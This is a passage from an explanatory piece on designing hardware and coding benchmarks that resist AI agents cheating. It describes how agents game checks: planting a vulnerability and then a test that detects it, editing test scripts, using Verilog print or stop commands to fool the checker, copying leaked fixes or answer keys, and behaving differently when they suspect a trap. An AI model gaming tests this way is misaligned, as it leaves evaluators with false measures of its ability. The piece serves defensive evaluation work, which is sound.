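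The tester should also limit which files the agent may change. MacDonald and colleagues ask their agents to prove each vulnerability with a working test, and a program accepts the proof only if the agent ran the project's own test tools and changed only test files. Otherwise, an agent could add the vulnerability itself and then submit a test that detects it. A model also reviews the tests and rejects any that replace the code under examination or would pass whether or not the flaw is there. In a repair task, the agent must be able to change the design but not the tests.

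A separate machine isn't enough if the submission can act while the tests run, as Sol's did. Verilog code can contain commands that print text, read files or stop the simulation, so the checker should remove or reject such commands in submitted designs and judge the circuit by its output signals rather than printed messages. It should also return as little information as possible between submissions.

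*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists two other leaks in coding tasks: a version history that still contains the fix, and access to the original change request. Builders who take bugs from public projects should delete all later history and either block internet access or limit it to approved sites. Cui and colleagues don't describe deleting history or restricting internet access.

Hidden tests protect against answers fitted to the visible tests. For the encryption core, the scoring program can choose new random keys and data for every run, so stored answers won't work. In *Evidence-Guided Repository-Level RTL Repair* (2026), the agent reproduces each failure and uses the reproduction to check its repair, while the researchers score the repair with tests the agent never sees. This gives the agent realistic feedback without revealing the final tests. In a detection suite, the hidden cases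 should include clean designs.

Someone also has to read the logs, because a final design that passes doesn't show how the agent produced it. It makes sense to read the logs of every success that took unusually few steps or came on a task that other models fail, and a random sample of the rest. Warning signs include opening files outside the design, searching for the project's name online and editing the test scripts.

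Reading logs can miss cheating, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds traps. Its builders planted a deliberate loophole in each of 89 software tasks, and a program detects when an agent uses it. They published all 2,225 logs, 25 per task. A hardware version could include a file that looks like an answer key but lists the wrong lines. An agent that reports those lines has almost certainly copied them. However, traps catch only the kinds of cheating their builders anticipated, and an agent may behave differently if it suspects a trap.

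METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so testers should state the rules clearly and publish them with the number of times the model broke them.

Logs are least useful for detecting memorised answers. If an agent downloads the clean version of OpenTitan, the log shows the download, but a model that memorised the code in training can identify the altered line without any comparison appearing in the log.
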